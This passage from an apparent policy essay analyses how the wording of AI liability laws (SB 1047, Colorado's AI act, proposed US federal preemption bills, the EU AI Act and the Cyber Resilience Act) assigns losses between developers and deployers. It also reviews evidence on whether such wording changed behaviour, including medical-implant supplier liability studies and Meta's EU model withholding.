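US states often apply their laws to companies that do business in the state, and Colorado's 2024 act did so for both developers and deployers. F clearly does business in Colorado if it sells its tool to an employer in Denver. It is harder to tell whether L does if it is in Texas, gives its weights away and has no Colorado customers. The same is true of a Kansas employer that hires one remote worker from Denver.

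SB 1047's definition of a developer did not refer to any location. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. Wiener replied that the threat made no sense, because the bill would cover developers doing business in California wherever they were headquartered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also dismissed talk of leaving as a negotiating tactic.

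They were probably right about the law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers, most of them in other states, must house pigs whose meat is sold in California. By the same reasoning, L could not escape a California statute by moving to Texas if it kept selling to Californians. But Wiener's reply depended on a condition that he could have written into the bill. Because the bill did not state it, L could have argued that California statutes do not normally apply to conduct elsewhere, such as training a model in Texas.

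Companies made the threats during a negotiation, and because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody can know whether any would have left. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but that law requires much less of them than the vetoed bill would have.

### Development for Congress, use for the states

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the bill would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. It defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". States could still regulate the use and deployment of models, and their general laws would still apply.

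American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that this boundary is hard to draw because companies keep fine-tuning and updating models after release. The word "its" makes the boundary even harder to draw, because when F fine-tunes L's published model, L's model is already deployed but F's version is not. Whether a state can regulate F's work therefore depends on whether F's version counts as a separate model.

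| State rule | Argument that it regulates development | Argument that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training data (California's AB 2013) | It concerns how L built the model | It only requires L to publish a document |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours (New York's RAISE Act) | It is part of a law about building frontier models | Many incidents happen after release |
| Test a model again after each update | The update is a new model that L has not deployed | The model is already on the market |
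| Tell employers what kinds of data trained a hiring tool (Colorado's 2026 act) | It concerns F's training | It applies when F supplies the tool |

A document from the office of Trahan, a sponsor of the draft, lists AB 2013 as displaced and describes the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The draft doesn't use that term, and a court might give the document little weight if the draft's text suggested otherwise.

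States could also try to regulate development indirectly. Suppose California forbids employers to use any model whose developer has not published a training-data summary. The rule regulates use, but its purpose is to make L publish a summary. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar tactic in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law prevented states from adding their own requirements for slaughterhouse operations, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court struck down the ban as it applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses, because otherwise any state could control them by regulating sales. L would cite that case, and California would answer that the phrase "specifically regulating" is narrower than the meat statute's wording.

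The draft could also leave a regulatory gap, because the wording DLA Piper quotes applies to any AI model, whereas the federal duties apply only to frontier developers. A state could be unable to regulate how a small firm like F trains its model, even though no federal rule replaced the state's. American Action Forum describes the displacement of state law as limited to frontier models, which would avoid the problem, so the drafters should specify which scope they intend.

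Trahan has since moved away from this approach. Hashim and colleagues report that her revised frontier bill, like the two other leading proposals in early December, would not override stronger state laws.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a March 2026 discussion draft, mostly avoids distinguishing between AI development and use. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), some of its provisions would displace state law that "conflicts with" them, and some titles expressly allow states to offer greater protection. A general savings clause preserves any "generally applicable law," such as common law and schemes of "sectoral governance."

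This lets more state law survive but makes it harder to predict which. Negligence law clearly survives. Colorado's 2026 act hardly looks general because it applies only to automated decision-making, but its coverage of jobs, loans and housing might make it "sectoral governance". The phrase "conflicts with" is also open to argument. If a federal rule gave L 15 days to report an incident and New York gave it 72 hours, L could obey both by reporting within 72 hours, but it would argue that Congress had meant to allow the longer period.

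The same doubt could decide who bears a loss. Blackburn's draft would make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when both contributed to a harm, while Colorado limits each firm's liability to its own share. In the Denver hiring case, the federal rule would let the applicants collect the whole award from F even if B could not pay its share. If the draft covered their claim, they would argue that the federal rule prevails because the two conflict. F would answer that the savings clause preserves Colorado's general statute on dividing fault.

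## Testing whether wording changed behaviour

Many arguments over AI clauses rest on predictions about behaviour, for example that volunteers will stop publishing code, laboratories will withhold models or engineers will leave California. A bill's amendment history shows who made such predictions and how legislators responded, but only people's later conduct can show whether the predictions were right.

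### How to read an amendment history

The procedure is fairly mechanical:

1. Collect every version of the bill, with dates.
2. Mark each change according to what it altered: the responsible party, the event that triggers the duty, the standard of care, an exemption or the remedy.
3. Look for an earlier submission that asked for the change.
4. Write down who would have borne a loss under the old wording, and who would bear it under the new.
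5. Once the wording takes effect, check whether the people it covers behave differently from similar people it does not cover.

The US Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 is a good text to practise on because economists later studied the behaviour Congress wanted to change. The Act protects suppliers of raw materials and parts for medical implants. President Bill Clinton vetoed a broader product liability bill in 1996, criticising its provision on these suppliers, and sponsors introduced a separate bill in February 1997. That September a House subcommittee approved a version that let courts bring a supplier back into a case after a finding against the implant's maker (The Gray Sheet, *Biomaterials suppliers could be reintroduced into device liability actions*). A committee replaced the whole text in July 1998 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*,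 1998). Clinton wrote that the final version answered his earlier criticism (*Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, 1998).

The second and fourth steps give roughly this result for the enacted text, U.S. Congress' *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998):

| Part of the rule | Before the Act | Under the Act | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Patients sued suppliers as well as implant makers | Suppliers are a separate category | Suppliers |
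| Trigger | Harm from any device | Harm from an implant, usually one meant to stay in the body for at least 30 days | Suppliers, for implants only |
| Standard | Courts generally found that suppliers had no duty to test implants or warn patients | A supplier is liable only if it made or sold the implant, or if its material broke the contract's specifications | Suppliers |
| Exemption | None | The Act gives no protection against claims over silicone-gel breast implants | Patients with those implants |
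| Remedy | A supplier might have to go through a full lawsuit | A supplier can ask for early dismissal, but a court can sometimes bring it back later | Mostly suppliers |

This record is good evidence that suppliers feared the cost of defending themselves, and it shows what Congress did and did not concede. It cannot show whether the fear was justified. Accounts differ even on the basic facts. Congress found that suppliers had "very rarely been held liable", while Clinton wrote that they never had been.

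A match between a submission and a later change to a bill does not prove that the submission caused the change. California's legislature adopted "reasonable care" in SB 1047 a month after Anthropic proposed it, but other critics also wanted changes. OpenUK's *Cyber Regulation Report 2026* (2026) credits the Cyber Resilience Act's open-source provisions to an eighteen-month effort by the Linux Foundation, Eclipse, Rust, Python and Apache, with GitHub's help. When so many organisations ask for the same thing, nobody can tell which of them persuaded the drafters. Private meetings leave no public record, and people like C rarely write to a committee. Companies also have good reason to exaggerate how badly a clause will hurt them.

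The fifth step is often impossible. SB 1047 and the 2023 FAIRR Act never became law, and Colorado's 2024 act never applied, so the best evidence on how liability affects suppliers comes from medicine.

### Five cents of polymer

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading US maker of jaw implants. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the polymer it supplied, about five cents' worth per implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

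Other suppliers faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants at about the same time. DuPont and several others stopped supplying makers of any permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer could honour them.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used these events to test whether a supplier's liability reduces its customers' innovation. They counted US patents in 2,696 narrow categories of medical device, by year of application, from 1985 to 1995. They classified a category as implants if at least 80 per cent of its patents concerned implants. They excluded jaw and breast implants, where the failures themselves could explain a decline, and compared the remaining implant categories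 with other medical devices before and after 1990. This difference-in-differences design assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without these events.

After 1990, implant categories averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 predicted from the comparison group, a shortfall of 36 per cent. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap grew as more suppliers left the market.

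Galasso and Luo tested whether implant patenting fell because implant makers feared being sued themselves or because patients wanted fewer implants. US firms' implant patenting fell significantly even relative to that of foreign implant makers, which faced the same US courts and customers but could buy materials from suppliers abroad. Applications to US regulators for the riskiest implants also fell, by about half on the preferred estimate. Data on 32 types of medical procedure showed no significant drop in demand for implants. Innovation fell among the suppliers' customers, although the suppliers were the ones sued. Polymer patenting did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were such a small part of the polymer business.

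US firms' implant patenting recovered relative to other devices within four or five years of the 1998 Act. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence that the Act caused the recovery, because implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered stronger indemnities. No later surge made up for the missing patents, so they were probably lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo estimate the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that figure does not fully count the injuries avoided, since some of the devices might have failed as badly as Vitek's.

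Suppliers left even though the legal standard already favoured them, because they had no inexpensive way to end a lawsuit. Calfee and Craswell's model of vague standards leaves out the cost of defending a case. A drafter who exempts L from liability but requires L to prove at trial that it qualifies may therefore leave much of the chilling effect in place.

Liability for product makers seems to work differently. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was being sued over a type of device, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new product of that type. But the effect did not spread to other types of device, patenting did not slow, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer. Earlier studies found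 that higher liability tends to go with more research spending and more patents.

### How far this applies to AI models

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, and L's position closely resembles DuPont's. L supplies one model to many industries and cannot follow what each of them does with it. F is small and could go bankrupt, as Vitek did, which would make its indemnity worthless and leave L as the only defendant with money. If L gives its weights away, it earns even less from F than DuPont earned from Vitek.

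There are also important differences:

- **Control over the harm.** DuPont could do little about the design of a jaw implant, but L's training affects what the assistant tells C. Making L liable could therefore buy safety that suing DuPont could not.
- **Substitutes.** Implant makers found replacement materials expensive to identify. F can probably switch to another open-weight model more easily, though it would have to test its assistant again.
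- **Withdrawal.** DuPont could stop deliveries, but L cannot take back weights that F has already downloaded. If liability chilled open-weight developers, the effect would show up in their next models.

The study's biggest limit is that the 1990 shock was a wave of lawsuits under unchanged law. It shows what happens when suppliers suddenly expect to be sued, but provides little evidence on whether clearer wording would have kept them in the market. Only the recovery after 1998 provides evidence on the effect of changing the law's text, and it is the weakest part of the evidence.

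### Volunteers and the Cyber Resilience Act

There is direct evidence on open-source developers, but only about what they intend to do. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey from January 2026 that included 109 non-commercial developers like V. The foundation had asked similar questions a year earlier.

| Answer from non-commercial developers | January 2025 | January 2026 |
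|---|---|---|
| Not sure whether the Act could apply to their contributions | 59% | 61% |
| Will contribute as usual | 58% | 58% |
| Concerned, but will continue for now | 25% | 22% |
| Thinking about reducing or stopping contributions | 5% | 6% |
| Clear information would reassure them | 75% | 59% |

The 6 per cent is about seven people, and the change from 5 per cent is well within sampling error. The survey was also likely to miss people who had already given up, because the foundation recruited respondents through its own subscribers, partner communities and social media. On these figures, the Act has worried many volunteers but so far driven away few.

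Strict rules probably did not cause the worry, because the adopted Act puts no duties on volunteers who do not monetise their software. Unclear drafting may have caused it, but so may unfamiliarity with the Act. Of the 843 people surveyed, 66 per cent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the Act, so many of the unsure volunteers have probably never read the exemption.

The Commission's guidance came out after the survey and explained the exemption without changing anyone's duties, so a repeat survey could test the effect of the wording. If the foundation repeats the survey in January 2027 and far fewer volunteers are unsure, unclear wording was probably part of the problem. If the share barely changes, the more likely problem is that volunteers do not hear about such documents. Only 25 per cent of respondents who knew something about the Act had learned of it through official EU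 channels.

Companies may have responded to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act before its duties applied. Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025), in *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, checked whether the 40 companies in Germany's main stock index had a public channel for outsiders to report security flaws. The share with one rose from 50 per cent in 2023 to over 90 per cent in 2025. In a survey that only a fifth of the companies answered, respondents named the Act and NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, among their reasons. The study had no comparison group outside the EU. Firms may have acted early because a duty to offer a contact point is cheap to meet and easy to understand.

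### Models and features withheld from the EU

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which handles text, images, audio and video, in the EU. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* reports that Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". That sounds like a complaint about unclear law, but the quoted phrase does not identify the law.

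A news report from the time, *Meta won't bring future multimodal AI models to EU*, traces the problem to privacy. Meta had announced that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and regulators ordered it to pause in June 2024 and then sent it dozens of questions.

Meta held back its multimodal models from the EU but still planned to release text-only ones there, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU*. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models cover both kinds, so the Act alone cannot easily explain the difference. The UK's privacy law is nearly identical to the EU's, yet Meta said it faced less uncertainty there, so the wording of the privacy law cannot be the whole explanation either. The way EU authorities applied it probably mattered more.

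By April 2025 the stated reason had changed. The Llama 4 licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, does not grant everyone rights to the multimodal models. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* reports that the exclusion covers companies and individuals based in the EU but not end users, and that Meta cited "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act. TestingCatalog's *Meta limits AI features in EU over Llama 4 licensing* links the exclusion to data protection instead. It reports that Meta's assistant launched in the EU without image generation and that Meta planned to start training on Europeans' public posts that May. The privacy dispute therefore seems to have been easing while the exclusion was still new, which gives some support to Meta's explanation.

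Commercial strategy also fits the facts. Meta was lobbying over EU rules, and withholding a popular free model puts pressure on lawmakers with little loss of revenue, because Meta earns nothing directly from the weights. A company in that position would blame uncertainty whether or not that was its main reason.

Unclear wording can also appeal to companies. *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source* (Willison, 2025) discusses a theory that Meta calls Llama "open source" because the AI Act has special rules for open-source models without requiring them to meet the usual definition. If this conjecture is right, the loose term encouraged Meta to claim an exemption.

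Apple's case has little to do with AI law. In 2024 it planned to keep Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, out of the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called this a "stunning open declaration" of anticompetitive behaviour. Apple brought most of the features to European iPhones in spring 2025.

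### Open-weight releases after August 2025

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the EU market before then have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August 2025, and xAI published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5, later that month, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC (2025). OpenAI could have gained two years to comply by releasing its models four days earlier, but evidently did not think this was worth doing.

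That is only weak evidence that the rules had no chilling effect. Most open models have only the lighter duties, fines were still a year away, and no one can count the models that companies quietly decided not to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes reports that Mistral committed to the Commission's voluntary code of practice, but describes the response of other open-weight developers as uncertain. Mistral is French and could hardly withdraw from its home market, so its decision may not indicate what the others will do.

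Smaller publishers rarely mention the AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) covers more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face, of which only 1,394 mentioned the Act. Publishers of the other pages may be relying on the open-source exemption, dealing with the law elsewhere or unaware of it. About four-fifths of the pages that mentioned the Act claimed compliance or assigned responsibility, sometimes to the people who download the model, though such a statement does not relieve a provider of its duties. One publisher wrongly treated the 10^23 threshold in the Commission's guidelines as part of the Act.

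The same study found one clear case of withdrawal. The publisher of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, retired them partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements and partly to tidy up its range of models.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports weekly download figures for Hugging Face models from June 2020 to August 2025, a baseline that ends just as the duties begin. A researcher could get better evidence by adding later data, counting new releases as well as downloads, and using Galasso and Luo's design.

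A researcher could measure the effect of strict rules by comparing open models above and below 10^25 operations, since only the smaller ones get the lighter duties. To measure the effect of unclear wording, the researcher could compare publishers who plainly qualify for the exemption with those whose status is doubtful, such as companies that sell technical support. If the wording matters, the doubtful group should publish less, and the gap should narrow when the Commission or a court clarifies who qualifies.
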